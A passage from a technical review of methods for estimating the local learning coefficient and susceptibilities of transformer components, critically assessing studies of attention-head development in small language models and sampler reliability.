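Step size affects the estimate less regularly. For $u^2v^2$, the correct value at these settings is 0.43. With the true minimum known, Cai's average-based estimate was 3.3 at the smallest step size, 0.30 at ten times that size, 0.40 at 500 times and 0.57 at 10,000 times. The chains started at $u = v = 0.2$, away from the minimum, and with the smallest steps they probably took too long to reach it.

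Cullen and colleagues recommend keeping all settings fixed, but a fixed $\gamma$ does not always impose the same constraint. If a head's weights double in size during training, the same displacement is half as large relative to them. To account for this, Cai makes the localization width proportional to the typical size of the network's weights. In the SGLD part of their study, Ji and colleagues used different step sizes and localization strengths for attention heads and MLP layers, so the differences between heads and MLPs in that part may come from the settings.

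Cullen and colleagues also suggest estimating at several temperatures, plotting the results against $1/\log(n\beta)$ and extrapolating to the limit. This should work well for a loss like $u^2v^2$, where the estimate converges slowly in exactly this form. In Pythia-1B, however, the number of constrained directions keeps growing with $n\beta$, so there is no reason to expect the plot to be a straight line.

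With fixed settings, Cullen and colleagues found that the final LLC grew linearly with both the prime $p$ and the number of hidden units $K$, as their theory predicts. This is a weak test because an estimator that simply grew with the size of the network would also pass. The theoretical value is $\frac12K(3p-1)$, almost exactly half the network's $3pK$ weights. For $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the theoretical value is 80,896 and half the number of weights is 81,408.

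### Chains that leave the trained model behind

A local measurement should describe the trained model. Ji and colleagues found that at the scale of Pythia-1B, standard SGLD chains move too far from the trained weights to do this. The chains move each weight by several times the typical size of the weights in its matrix and change the model's predictions.

Their SGLD settings make this unsurprising. They ran two chains for every component, every layer and the full model at 154 checkpoints, with $n\beta = 1.77$ throughout and the last 60 steps of each chain as retained draws. At this $n\beta$, a setting that raises the loss by 0.5 is still 41% as likely as one that does not raise it at all. For a weight that does not affect the loss, one can calculate how far the sampler's noise moves it by the end of a run, and how far it would move if the run lasted long enough for $\gamma$ to stop it:

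| Part of the model | Step size | $\gamma$ | Steps | Typical movement by the end | Typical movement that $\gamma$ allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.000025 | 0.012 | 160 | 0.063 | 9.1 |
| One MLP | 0.000015 | 0.025 | 160 | 0.049 | 6.3 |
| One layer | 0.00001 | 0.05 | 180 | 0.042 | 4.5 |
| Full model | 0.000005 | 0.1 | 210 | 0.032 | 3.2 |

If weights are typically around 0.02 or smaller, a movement of 0.063 is several times the size of a weight. As with Carroll and colleagues' settings, the length of the run limits this movement, while $\gamma$ has little effect, so the weights would drift further in a longer run.

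Strengthening the localization causes the opposite problem. Limiting a weight of size 0.02 to movements of about a tenth of its size would require a $\gamma$ of about 250,000. At $n\beta = 1.77$, the loss would then halve a weight's variance only in directions with a curvature of about 140,000. In flatter directions, the draws would mostly reflect the localization term, which is the same for every component. Ji and colleagues found in practice that localization strong enough to preserve the predictions left only the prior, so the draws contained almost no information about the loss.

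In principle, one can raise $n\beta$ along with $\gamma$ so that the loss still affects the draws within a small region. Ji and colleagues tried this for seven components at six checkpoints, using a more careful sampler that computed exact gradients and accepted or rejected each step. In the settings where the chains passed their convergence checks, the posterior was still nearly the same as the prior. At the highest values of $n\beta$, where the loss should have had a strong effect, the chains failed the checks. They had to take small steps because of the steepest directions, so they explored the other directions slowly.

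An estimate from a drifting chain still measures how much the loss rises when the weights move a long way. Ji and colleagues compared these estimates with the quartic coefficient, which describes how far the loss departs from a parabola. Across training, the two had a median partial rank correlation of 0.50 after adjusting for curvature and other variables. The Fisher trace, which measures the curvature at the trained weights, had almost no association with the drifting estimates (−0.07). Interpreting these estimates as a count of the directions that the trained model constrains would therefore be a mistake.

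In the MNIST networks too, the loss hardly restricted the overall movement of the weights. At the checkpoints Cai examined, the chains moved the weights by 0.99 to 1.01 times the localization width, which at Cai's main setting equals the typical size of a weight. How far a network can move and still be the same model depends on how its predictions change, which the experimenter needs to measure separately.

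### Short chains and correlated draws

Successive SGLD draws are very similar because each step changes the weights only slightly. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give an equally precise average. With the settings of Carroll and colleagues described earlier ($n\beta = 30$ and a step size of 0.00005), the loss in a direction with curvature 1 yields about one independent value every 1,300 steps. They kept 1,500 steps per chain, so the effective sample size for that direction is roughly one per chain and about nine across eight chains. The total loss is more stable than this suggests, because random errors in many directions partly cancel. In flatter directions, however, a chain may not reach its long-run spread, and these errors add up.

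The simplest diagnostic is a plot of the loss along the chain, which should level off after the burn-in. Ji and colleagues checked this in their SGLD runs for 20,654 combinations of component and checkpoint. In 90.5% of them, the average loss was higher in the second half of the 60 retained draws than in the first. The loss was still rising, so the estimates depend on when sampling stops. Estimates from the last 60 steps were typically 1.9 times as large as those from all 160 steps. Ji and colleagues therefore call the results finite-horizon sampling responses and do not treat them as posterior averages.

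A more formal check is the statistic $\hat R$, which compares the variation between chains with the variation within each chain and is close to 1 if the chains agree. For their more careful sampler, Ji and colleagues required $\hat R$ below 1.01 and an effective sample size above 400, with four chains of 1,024 retained draws each. They sampled every setting twice, once with the real loss and once with its parabolic approximation. Both runs passed for the loss in 405 of the 630 pairs, but only 329 pairs passed for every recorded quantity, so a chain can look settled in its loss while something else is still changing. Cai's variance estimator needs a large enough effective sample size for the squared loss as well as for the loss.

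None of these checks can detect a region that no chain has visited. SGLD chains normally start from the same trained weights, so if they all move slowly, they can give similar estimates that are all wrong. Weights can also keep drifting along a flat direction for millions of steps without visibly changing the loss.

A chain can converge to the wrong distribution. In Cai's test with the loss $u^2$, the true coefficient was 0.5. Doubling the step size raised the long-run value of the average-based estimate from 0.526 to 0.556, and that of the variance-based estimate from 0.554 to 0.617. Longer chains would only give these wrong values more precisely. Detecting this error requires repeating the run with a smaller step size. A chain that has drifted far from the trained model can also pass every convergence check.

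### Whether rankings and trends survive

Researchers often accept that the absolute values of these estimates are unreliable and rely on comparisons. Cullen and colleagues, for example, keep the sampler's settings fixed, explicitly treat the scale of the LLC as arbitrary and interpret only relative changes. Some evidence supports this approach. Hitchcock and Hoogland's samplers often ranked linear networks correctly even when the values were too low. In Ji and colleagues' SGLD runs, using only the last 60 steps nearly doubled the estimates but hardly changed the ranking of the 144 components, with a median correlation of 0.994 between the two rankings. In Cai's networks, the corrected estimate fell and later rose in 19 of 20 combinations of network and localization width.

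Comparisons are reliable only if the error is about the same for everything being compared, and several of these errors vary. The bias from an unfinished minimum shrinks during training. The share of minibatch noise in Cai's networks went up and then down, which was enough to turn a rise into a fall. Changing $\gamma$ affects heads with many shallow directions more than heads with a few steep ones. The correlation of 0.994 shows that the ranking does not depend much on which steps one averages. But both rankings come from the same drifting chains, so the correlation does not rule out these problems or show that chains closer to the trained model would give the same ranking.

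Agreement on a trend can also be less informative than it looks, because two quantities that both rise slowly during training will correlate strongly whether or not they are related. Ji and colleagues compared each component's SGLD estimates over training with the accuracy of a probe for the distance to the last unclosed bracket. The median correlation was 0.71 for the values but only 0.05 for the changes between successive checkpoints. Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC estimated from training data alone, averaged over 100 random seeds, rose to a peak and then fell as their networks began to generalise. The pattern held for other primes, network widths, learning rates and weight decays, which is good evidence that the estimate responds to a real change in the network. But every run used the same sampler settings, so the result does not show that the pattern would hold with a different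 $\gamma$.

A stronger defence would compare the estimates with something measured without sampling. Urdshals and colleagues compared them with compressibility for whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. If the LLC measures how much information it takes to specify the weights, a model with a lower LLC should tolerate more compression, such as coarser rounding of its weights, before its loss rises. They found that the estimates correlated closely with compressibility, in some cases linearly.

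If the estimates predict how well a model compresses, that is valuable evidence at a scale where the exact coefficient is unknown, because purely random sampling error would not predict compression. However, it does not show that the estimates are close to the exact coefficient. Rounding the weights to multiples of a small step $\Delta$ raises a parabolic loss by about $\Delta^2/24$ times the sum of its curvatures, so an estimate that measured only total curvature could also predict how much rounding a model tolerates. The check also covers only whole models, and an estimator could order those correctly while confusing two heads in the same layer.

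### What a report of an estimate should state

A reader can judge an LLC estimate for a component only if the report gives:

- the loss and the data, and evidence of how close the trained weights are to a minimum of that loss, such as the size of the full gradient and the number of negative estimates;
- $n\beta$, $\gamma$, the units of the weights, the sampler, its step size and the minibatch size;
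- the number of chains, the burn-in and the retained draws, with loss plots, $\hat R$ and effective sample sizes;
- how the experimenter measured the baseline loss, and how much of the result is minibatch noise;
- how far the draws moved the weights relative to their typical size, and how much the predictions changed;
- the value that draws from the localization term alone would give;
- whether the ranking or trend persists at other values of $n\beta$, $\gamma$ and the step size.

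## Experiments on the complexity of attention heads in small transformers

Wang and colleagues introduced the weight-refined LLC in a study of one small language model with 16 attention heads. They estimated each head's LLC throughout training to see whether heads with different functions had different LLC curves. They could check this because the model was small enough for them to identify each head's function by other means.

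### The model and the sampler

The two-layer, attention-only model has about three million weights and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, and it reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time. The researchers trained it for 50,000 steps on part of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes source code. They name each head by its layer and its number, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

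In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) had already tracked the whole model's LLC through the same training run. They divided training into stages at the points where the LLC estimate levelled off, then looked for changes in the model during each stage.

| Training steps | Main change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
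| 900–6,500 | Learns common phrases of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads start to form, and the whole-model LLC falls |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

They could not explain why the LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, but suggested it might have to do with interactions between heads. They presented the work as a case study and did not claim that other transformers go through the same stages.

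For the single-head estimates, Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 draws each, with $n\beta = 30$, $\gamma = 200$, a step size of 0.001 and no burn-in. With localization this strong, a weight that doesn't affect the loss needs only about ten steps to reach its full spread, compared with about four million under Carroll and colleagues' settings, so leaving out the burn-in should lower the estimates by only about 2%. The settings also determine how much each direction contributes to the estimate. A direction counts as half constrained at a curvature of $\gamma/n\beta$, or about 6.7. One with a curvature of 100 contributes 0.47, and one with a curvature of 1 contributes 0.07.

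The estimate may be unreliable for two reasons. First, the draws stay close to the trained head only if its weights are typically much larger than 0.07, the full spread of an unconstrained weight. Second, the step size may be too large for the directions with the highest curvature. According to the SGLD formula, the sampler is unstable in any direction with a curvature above about 127, and Wang and colleagues put the largest curvature of the whole model at about 5,000 at its peak. A single head may have no unstable directions, but if it does, the draws would overshoot and the estimate would be too high.

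### Grouping heads by their curves

To test whether the curves reflect what heads do, the researchers needed labels that did not depend on the LLC. Hoogland and colleagues had identified the previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4) and the induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) from their attention patterns. The current-token head is 0:5, and the other 11 heads are multigram heads.

An automatic procedure compared the tokens most affected by ablation with templates for repeated sequences, bracket-like pairs, a list of phrases with gaps, and runs of consecutive tokens, in that order. Among the three heads labelled as bracket heads, the bracket template accounted for 98% of the tokens for head 1:5, 43% for 1:3 and 23% for 0:7. The label for 0:7 therefore depends heavily on manual inspection, which suggested that the procedure had missed many bracket-like cases.

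The heads' LLC curves look alike early in training and then separate, and heads of the same type tend to have curves of similar height and shape. Wang and colleagues checked this with K-means, an algorithm that sorts curves into a chosen number of groups so that each curve is close to its group's average. With two groups, K-means separated the two induction heads in layer 1 from the six multigram heads, and three other clustering algorithms gave the same result. With four groups, the multigram heads split into three pairs. One pair was the bracket heads, 1:3 and 1:5, but the other two did not match any obvious difference in what the heads do.

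The match was worse in layer 0. With two groups, the multigram head 0:0 was placed with the previous-token and current-token heads. With three groups, either 0:0 or the current-token head split off, depending on the algorithm, so neither clustering recovered the three types. This may be because 0:0 developed unusually, which could have affected its curve. Partway through training, it spread its attention over the spaces in the preceding text, and it became an ordinary multigram head only later.

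The agreement in layer 1 is evidence, but there were only eight heads to sort, and picking two at random would find the induction heads one time in 28. Wang and colleagues also chose the number of groups by eye, because the standard measures of cluster quality did not work well with so few curves. They joined each head's curve for the training text to its curve for computer code before clustering, so the groups do not show how well the weight-refined LLC alone would separate the heads.

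K-means also doesn't label the groups it finds. Ji and colleagues describe the study as separating the roles of heads in models with known mechanisms. The curves showed only that two heads in one group had developed similarly, and the evidence that they were induction heads came from attention patterns and ablation.

### Long lists and short rules

In layer 1, the induction and bracket heads ended training with lower estimates than the heads that had memorised many phrases. Among the multigram heads, the final estimate correlated with the number of different multigrams the researchers had counted for each head.

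The result fits the interpretation of the LLC as an amount of information, but the count is a rough measure of how much a head has stored. It covers only the 1,000 tokens that ablation affected most, and a run of consecutive tokens counts only if it appears at least twice among them. A head can therefore score at most 500, and a head whose 1,000 tokens all came from different phrases would score zero. The researchers also compiled part of the list of phrases with gaps by reading the heads' examples, so the count depends partly on which phrases they noticed.

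Other work on small transformers has linked lower complexity to specialised heads. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that the whole-model LLC falls as a transformer learns more structured solutions to an algorithmic task, such as giving its heads separate roles. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), for example, the two heads of a sorting model first copy overlapping parts of the vocabulary, and later each handles its own contiguous ranges. These results support the link between specialised heads and lower complexity, but they concern the LLC of the whole model, so they do not support the ranking of individual heads.

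The ranking also doesn't show which rule a head follows, since the induction heads and the bracket heads do different jobs but both have low estimates.

### Two induction heads and computer code

The two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had nearly the same weight-refined LLC at the end of training, so Wang and colleagues could not tell them apart by that measurement alone. They then re-estimated the LLC of every head using the loss on code from GitHub. As they had predicted, the estimates were higher than on the training text for the induction heads and lower for heads that store phrases rare in code. The estimate for 1:6 was also clearly higher than for 1:7, which led them to predict that 1:6 specialises in the kinds of repetition common in code.

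The ablation examples described earlier supported this, with more punctuation and special characters for 1:6 than for 1:7. The researchers could therefore use another method to confirm a difference they had first found with the geometric measurement. However, with only two heads to choose from, a guess would have been right half the time, and the comparison relied on reading selected examples. A stronger test would ablate each head and compare the average rise in loss on code and on ordinary prose.

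The curves for code also suggested that head 1:7 formed before 1:6, since its curve rose and peaked several thousand steps earlier. Wang and colleagues tested this with the in-context learning score, which is the average loss on the 500th token of a text minus the average loss on the 50th. The score falls when the model starts to make good use of earlier text. With 1:7 ablated, any remaining improvement has to come from 1:6 or other heads. The score then fell when 1:6's curve peaked, and with 1:6 ablated instead, it fell when 1:7's curve peaked. This is better evidence than the selected examples, because it compares the timing of two separately measured curves.

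Changing the data usually made less difference for the whole model. The LLC curve kept roughly the same shape and moved up or down on encyclopedia articles, children's stories, scientific abstracts and several human languages, but not on code. The estimates were highest for mathematics abstracts, followed by computer science, physics and economics, which did not surprise the researchers. For several of these datasets, the LLC fell from step 5,500 to step 8,000 instead of from 6,500 to 8,500. Wang and colleagues think this earlier fall probably came from raising $n\beta$ from 23 to 30, so a modest change in the sampler's settings may move an apparent stage boundary by hundreds of steps.

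### The multigram circuit

A single attention head can learn many short phrases, but longer or nested patterns may require heads in different layers to work together. Wang and colleagues suspected that heads began working together in this way around step 6,500, when the two-layer model stopped behaving like a one-layer model. They also suspected that heads would have to lose some of the simple phrases they had learned to free capacity for this.

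They tested this idea by training a one-layer transformer on the same kind of data and using its predictions in place of real text. The loss was the average KL divergence from the one-layer model's predictions $M$ to those of the two-layer model $f_w$:

$$\ell(w; M) = \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(M(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,f_w(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

A one-layer model can't combine heads from different layers, so the researchers treated a head's LLC under this loss as a measure of how much information the head encoded about simple phrases.

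Early in training, these estimates were close to the ordinary ones. From around step 6,500 they fell relative to the ordinary estimates for every head, but by different amounts. The large drops for the induction, previous-token and current-token heads were easy to explain, since those heads had taken on other roles. Surprisingly, the estimates for the multigram heads in layer 0 fell just as sharply, even though ablation suggested that these heads predicted multigrams throughout training. The researchers concluded that the layer 0 heads were forgetting simple phrases and starting to pass information to the multigram heads in layer 1.

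The estimate could also have dropped because the two models' predictions diverged, even if the layer-0 heads encoded as much information about simple phrases as before. The two-layer model was never trained to imitate the one-layer model, so its weights need not be at a minimum of this loss, and they probably moved further from one as its predictions improved. The MNIST experiments showed that a slope at the trained weights lowers the estimate. With $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 200$, a constant slope of 1 lowers it by 4.5.

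The evidence for the circuit comes mostly from three other tests, none of which uses the sampler. In the first, Wang and colleagues repeated the ablation analysis at step 8,500 and compared the results with those from the end of training. The heads that completed several phrases were in a different layer by the end. At step 8,500, head 0:0 completed phrases such as "years ago", and head 0:7 helped to complete "more … than". By the end of training, head 1:0 completed the phrases like "years ago", head 1:1 had replaced 0:7 for "more … than", and 0:0 completed only words such as "Santiago".

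The second test used path patching, which alters the signal along one route through the network. The researchers ablated all the multigram heads in layer 0 and recorded the resulting output of the bracket head 1:5. They then ran the model normally but substituted that recorded output. Any change in the loss had to come from what the layer-0 multigram heads supply to 1:5. On synthetic sentences with nested brackets, the substitution started to raise the loss at about the predicted time. With unnested brackets, it raised the loss somewhat between steps 8,500 and 17,000, but very little by the end of training. This is the strongest evidence for the circuit, because it shows that 1:5 relies on the earlier heads for nested brackets, the harder task, but hardly at all for unnested ones. The test doesn't show which of the five layer-0 heads matter, and it covers only one of the six multigram heads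 in layer 1.

For the other heads, the researchers relied on K-composition, a score calculated from the weights alone. It measures how much of what an earlier head writes to the residual stream can affect where a later head attends:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert\; \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ determines where a head attends, $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes, and the bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. The scores between multigram heads in the two layers fell between steps 900 and 6,500. After step 8,500 they started to rise together, while the scores between multigram heads and induction heads started to fall. This is what one would expect if the multigram heads were forming their own circuit, though a high score shows only that the heads could communicate.

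The LLC estimates helped the researchers decide where and when to look, and the activation-based tests gave them good reason to believe they had found a circuit. The circuit may also help explain the fall in the whole-model LLC that Hoogland and colleagues left unexplained, because the multigram heads' weight-refined LLCs start to fall at about the same time.

### Comparison with curvature

The LLC estimates would be less interesting if a simpler measurement gave the same results. Wang and colleagues first compared them with the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. They estimated the trace by multiplying the matrix by random vectors, which takes a similar amount of computation to estimating the LLC.

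For the whole model, the trace changed at some of the same stage boundaries as the LLC but did not show the one at step 6,500. After step 17,000, the LLC mostly stopped rising while the trace continued to rise. For single heads, the trace partly separated the types in layer 0, but in layer 1 it did not clearly distinguish the induction head 1:6 from the multigram heads. The curves for single heads were noisy, and those for code were too noisy to interpret. The partial agreement supports the LLC because the trace uses second derivatives at one setting of the weights while SGLD uses first derivatives at many settings, so the two are unlikely to share errors.

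They also measured the trace of the Fisher information for the whole model. It resembled the Hessian trace but was noisier, because they had to generate new text from the model at every checkpoint.

Finally, the researchers counted the directions with curvature above a threshold, a measure that is in principle closer to the LLC than the trace is. They tried a fixed threshold of 500 and a threshold of 7% of the largest curvature. The two counts gave different curves, neither of which showed clear stages, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. Under the LLC settings for a single head, a direction counts as half constrained at a curvature of 6.7. The fixed threshold was 75 times that value, so it left out most of the range that the LLC estimates depend on. A threshold near 6.7 would have been a fairer comparison.

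The introduction to the paper's appendices states that the LLC "consistently outperforms" these other measurements. This claim is too strong, because the researchers themselves considered two of the comparisons inconclusive. They also found that tuning mattered for the LLC but made little difference to the Hessian trace, so the LLC may have benefited from more careful preparation. The evidence supports their more limited conclusion that the LLC gave a clearer picture of this model's development than the Hessian trace did.

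### Comparison with ablation

Ablation was a stronger alternative to the LLC. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with zero, with its average, or with its output on a different text, and recorded the rise in loss throughout training. All three versions picked out the previous-token heads, the current-token head and the induction head 1:7. The LLC separated 1:6 and the current-token head from the others more clearly than ablation did, and it was better at showing that 0:0 would end up as a multigram head. Ablation was better at showing that 0:0 behaved unusually for much of training.

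Ablation also takes less compute. The version that replaces a head's output with its output on a different text separated the types of head best. At the end of training, this version ranked the heads in nearly the same order as the LLC, and the Hessian trace gave a similar order.

This makes the final LLC values harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues read a high value as a sign of complexity, but disrupting the heads with high values also did the most damage. Heads that store many phrases may affect more predictions. Separating the two explanations would require heads that are important but simple, or complex but unimportant, and the good match between the rankings suggests that this model has few of either.

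### Other training runs

The researchers trained three more models with the same architecture and data but different random seeds. Two of the four models, including the original, developed two induction heads and two previous-token heads, while the other two developed one of each. Every model had a single current-token head, and the remaining heads seemed to be multigram heads.

Wang and colleagues then took the groups they had fitted to the original model and applied them to the new models' curves. The groups mostly carried over, although the induction head was head 1:0 in one model and 1:6 in another. This is a more convincing test than the original clustering, because the researchers had not fitted the groups to the new curves. In layer 0, the clustering mistakenly put a previous-token head with the current-token heads in one model, and failed to separate the current-token head from the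 rest in another.

Some of the new models had no period in which the whole-model LLC fell, but the estimates for their multigram heads always started to fall after the second stage. This part of the pattern for individual heads was therefore more consistent than the stages of the whole model. The code result is harder to replicate because only one of the new models has two induction heads to compare. The detailed tests of the multigram circuit, such as the one on head 1:5, come from the original model. Later studies have also used this model, including *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which takes its head labels from the earlier work.

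### Why the final values were not enough

Wang and colleagues say they could not have grouped the heads confidently without seeing each head's estimate change during training. The final value has an unknown error, and the full curve also shows when a head started to change and whether its estimate later fell. For example, the two induction heads had almost the same final value but formed thousands of steps apart. The researchers also found the multigram circuit by comparing two sets of curves around step 6,500, and confirmed it partly by repeating ablations at an earlier checkpoint.

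Comparing curves also helps with sampling error if the error is the same at every checkpoint, since a constant error does not change a curve's shape. But the error from measuring before training has reached a minimum shrinks as training continues, so it could still distort the curves. Wang and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the values but have reason to trust the order of the heads.

Similar curves are direct evidence only that two heads developed in similar ways. In this model, similar development was a good predictor of similar function, perhaps because each kind of head forms at a characteristic time. But two heads with different functions could form at the same time and have curves that are hard to tell apart, and this is more likely in a model with hundreds of heads. The approach also requires checkpoints saved throughout training, and developers of large models often release only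 the final weights.

The lack of MLP layers may matter as much as the model's size. Without them, only the attention heads and the input and output tables can store phrases. In a model with MLP layers, those layers could store some of the phrases instead of the heads, and the difference between heads with long lists and heads with short rules might be smaller.

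## Experiments on how components respond to different kinds of text

Wang and colleagues grouped 16 heads by their LLC curves, which required checkpoints from throughout training. Baker and colleagues tried to group the same heads using only the model's final weights. They measured how each head responds to individual tokens, which also gives some idea of what kind of text each group specializes in.

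### What the heads have in common

The researchers sampled 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen datasets, including computer code, patents, court opinions, emails and machine-generated mathematics problems. They estimated a susceptibility for each pair of token and head, using four SGLD chains of 100 draws each with $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$. They then standardized each head's values and applied principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the singular value decomposition, to each layer separately. Each component assigns a weight to every token and a weight, called a loading, to every head in the layer. The first component accounts for the most variation.

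| Principal component | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95.34% | 99.14% |
| Second | 1.83% | 0.39% |
| Third | 0.73% | 0.11% |
| Average of the other five | 0.42% | 0.07% |

The first component has nearly the same loading on every head, so it describes a response common to all the heads in a layer. If every pair of heads had the same correlation $r$, the first component's share of the variance would be $(1+7r)/8$. Under that assumption, the measured shares imply correlations of about 0.95 in layer 0 and 0.99 in layer 1. A token's susceptibility in one layer-1 head therefore predicts its susceptibility in the other seven almost exactly.

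The shared response is mostly positive for word endings, induction patterns and closing brackets, and mostly negative for spaces and for tokens that start a new word. Baker and colleagues interpret this pattern as word segmentation, since a model that receives text as fragments of words has to learn where words begin and end.

Part of this pattern may instead come from the extra term in the estimator, which raises the values in every head for tokens that the model predicts much worse when all its weights change. These are plausibly tokens that are easy to predict from context, such as the end of a long word, whereas the first token of a new word is often hard to predict. This difference would produce the same signs as the first component. Repeating the analysis without the extra term would test this explanation.

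A response that all the heads share cannot show how they differ, so the differences must be in the remaining 4.66% of the variation in layer 0 and 0.86% in layer 1. These differences are small. For a typical token, the second component changes a head's value by about 0.14 standard deviations in layer 0 and 0.06 in layer 1.

### The induction circuit

Across tokens, the second component contrasts induction patterns with word endings. Across heads, it has positive loadings for the two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4), the current-token head (0:5) and the two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7), and negative loadings for the other 11 heads. Baker and colleagues count all five heads with positive loadings as the induction circuit. Picking three heads at random from layer 0 and two from layer 1 would produce this group with probability 1 in 1,568.

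The same split appeared in three more models trained from different random seeds, where the circuit occupies different heads. In one of them, the induction heads are 1:1 and 1:3. This result is the best evidence that susceptibilities carry information about function. Susceptibilities also improve on the LLC curves, because they need no earlier checkpoints and the token side of the component indicates which text the group serves.

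The component shows less about how the circuit works. A previous-token head and an induction head do different jobs, but they are on the same side of the component because the model needs both to continue a repeated phrase. The component doesn't show that the previous-token head supplies information to the induction head, or that the induction head copies anything.

Baker and colleagues also conclude that the other heads suppress induction patterns. The second principal component is weak evidence for this, because PCA makes the components perpendicular. If the first component has equal loadings on all the heads, the loadings of the second must add up to about zero, so some heads will have the opposite sign from others regardless of what the heads do.

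The distribution of values on patent text is more direct evidence. The layer-1 multigram heads have higher susceptibilities to induction tokens than to tokens in general, which is the sign expected from suppression. But the induction head 1:6 does too, to a lesser extent, probably because the shared response raises the values for these tokens in every head and the second component only partly offsets this in 1:6. If so, we can interpret differences between heads but not the sign for a single head.

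The third component has a weaker connection to known functions. Closing brackets have strongly negative values in both layers, and the five heads with positive loadings include the three bracket heads (0:7, 1:3 and 1:5) and 1:4, which seems to specialize in verb-particle phrases.

Ten fresh samples of tokens gave almost the same components, so the result does not depend on which tokens the researchers chose. The result could still depend on the SGLD draws, because they varied only the tokens. In a second analysis, they used susceptibilities to whole datasets at 29 checkpoints. One component separated the layer-1 multigram heads from the other heads. In the next component, the induction heads had large loadings of one sign and the current-token head had a large loading of the opposite sign. This analysis confirms the difference between induction and multigram heads, but does not put the whole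 circuit in one group.

### The same token in different contexts

A head's susceptibility for a token can depend on how the token is used. In scientific papers, head 0:0 has positive susceptibilities for "to" as an ordinary word and negative ones for "to" as part of a LaTeX command. On the discussion site Hacker News, head 1:7 has positive susceptibilities for a slash in a web address and negative ones for a slash between two alternatives.

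Individual tokens can also help explain why a head responds unusually to a whole dataset. Head 0:1 had a much more negative susceptibility to code than most heads. Baker and colleagues compared it with 0:0 on about 163,000 code tokens, of which about 43,000 were single spaces. The average susceptibility to a space was −1.89 in 0:1 and −1.49 in 0:0. This difference accounts for nearly a third of the gap between the two heads' total negative susceptibility. Spaces are also more common in code than in court opinions or Hacker News posts.

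This usefully explains which inputs make head 0:1 stand out. But 0:1 is a previous-token head, and its strong response to spaces does not indicate that it attends one position back.

### New information or noise

Baker and colleagues checked whether a simpler measurement would give the same values as susceptibilities. For heads 0:0 and 1:2, on code and on mathematics problems, they compared each token's susceptibility with the change in its loss when they ablated the head by setting its output to zero. The correlations were negligible. Susceptibilities also correlated very little with the token's ordinary loss. In one court opinion, the repeated phrases stood out clearly in the susceptibilities of head 1:4 but not in the ablation results or the loss.

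The researchers take this to mean that susceptibilities are not redundant, but random errors or the shared response would also give a low correlation. In layer 1, only 0.86% of a typical head's variation is specific to that head. If this part correlated perfectly with ablation and the shared part were uncorrelated with ablation, the overall correlation would be only about 0.09, or about 0.22 in layer 0. A better comparison would remove the shared response first. It would also include the induction heads, because 0:0 and 1:2 are both multigram heads and the effects of induction heads are easier to predict.

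The susceptibilities are unlikely to be pure noise, because they reveal the induction circuit in four models and distinguish two meanings of a slash. Still, they may contain a lot of noise that looks like structure. All the tokens in a head's column share the same 400 draws, so two tokens whose losses rise and fall together across those draws will get similar susceptibilities, even if the draws happen to give the wrong covariance for both. Groups of similar tokens can therefore be real even when the values that connect them to a particular head are wrong. Running the sampler twice and correlating the two sets of values, after removing the shared response, would show how much of this noise there is.

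Baker and colleagues also ran a check concerning prediction and suppression neurons, which raise or lower particular tokens' probabilities. Multiplying a head's output matrix by the model's output table gives the direct effect of each of the head's internal dimensions on every token. They averaged these effects for each token and compared the average with the head's average susceptibility to that token. The relationship was very weak in every head, and its direction varied between heads.

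This rules out one simple hypothesis, but the test was limited. Researchers identify prediction and suppression neurons by a few unusually large effects in one direction, and averaging over a head's dimensions can hide these effects. The direct effect also excludes any effect a layer-0 head has through layer 1.

### Development during training

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the same transformer's susceptibilities through training. It mainly uses UMAP, an algorithm that draws a low-dimensional map of high-dimensional data and is designed to keep neighbouring points together. Each point on the map is a token in its context, positioned according to the susceptibilities of all 16 heads. UMAP can distort large distances and make uneven data look evenly spread, so the researchers rely only on large patterns they also found in the original data.

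The map is long and thin because one component accounts for most of the variation. That component's share fell from 98.81% at step 900 to 95.19% at the end of training, so the remaining variation, which distinguishes the heads, grew about fourfold as a share of the total, from 1.19% to 4.81%. The kinds of token had hardly separated at step 900. Between steps 900 and 9,000, the average responses to them changed rapidly, and word starts and word endings moved towards opposite ends of the map. Induction patterns separated from other text as the induction circuit formed.

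Word segmentation is unlikely to be the original reason the heads respond alike, though it may describe their shared response at the end of training. At step 900 their responses were already almost identical, but the map did not yet separate word starts from word endings.

On the map, many spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, separated from the main body of points and formed what the researchers call a "spacing fin". They associate it with counting spaces and say that nobody had noticed it in the model before. The fin appears partly because the small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens. The other three seeds produced very similar maps. The separation shows that the heads respond to these tokens in an unusual way, but the positions of points on a map cannot establish whether any head computes a count.

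### Models of physical systems

It is hard to predict which component a change in natural text should affect. Physical simulations can make this easier. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a small transformer to predict the motion of 64 particles in a box. Only the attention heads can carry information between particles, so they should be essential for predicting collisions.

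To define a susceptibility, the researchers needed a way to vary the number of collisions in the data. They used the total collision force $\psi(x)$ in each state $x$ and gave more weight to states with a large force:

$$q_h(x) \propto q(x)\, e^{h\psi(x)}$$

The susceptibility at $h=0$ is then, approximately,

$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}_w\bigl(\phi_C(w),\ \mathrm{Cov}_x(\psi(x), \ell(x,w))\bigr)$$

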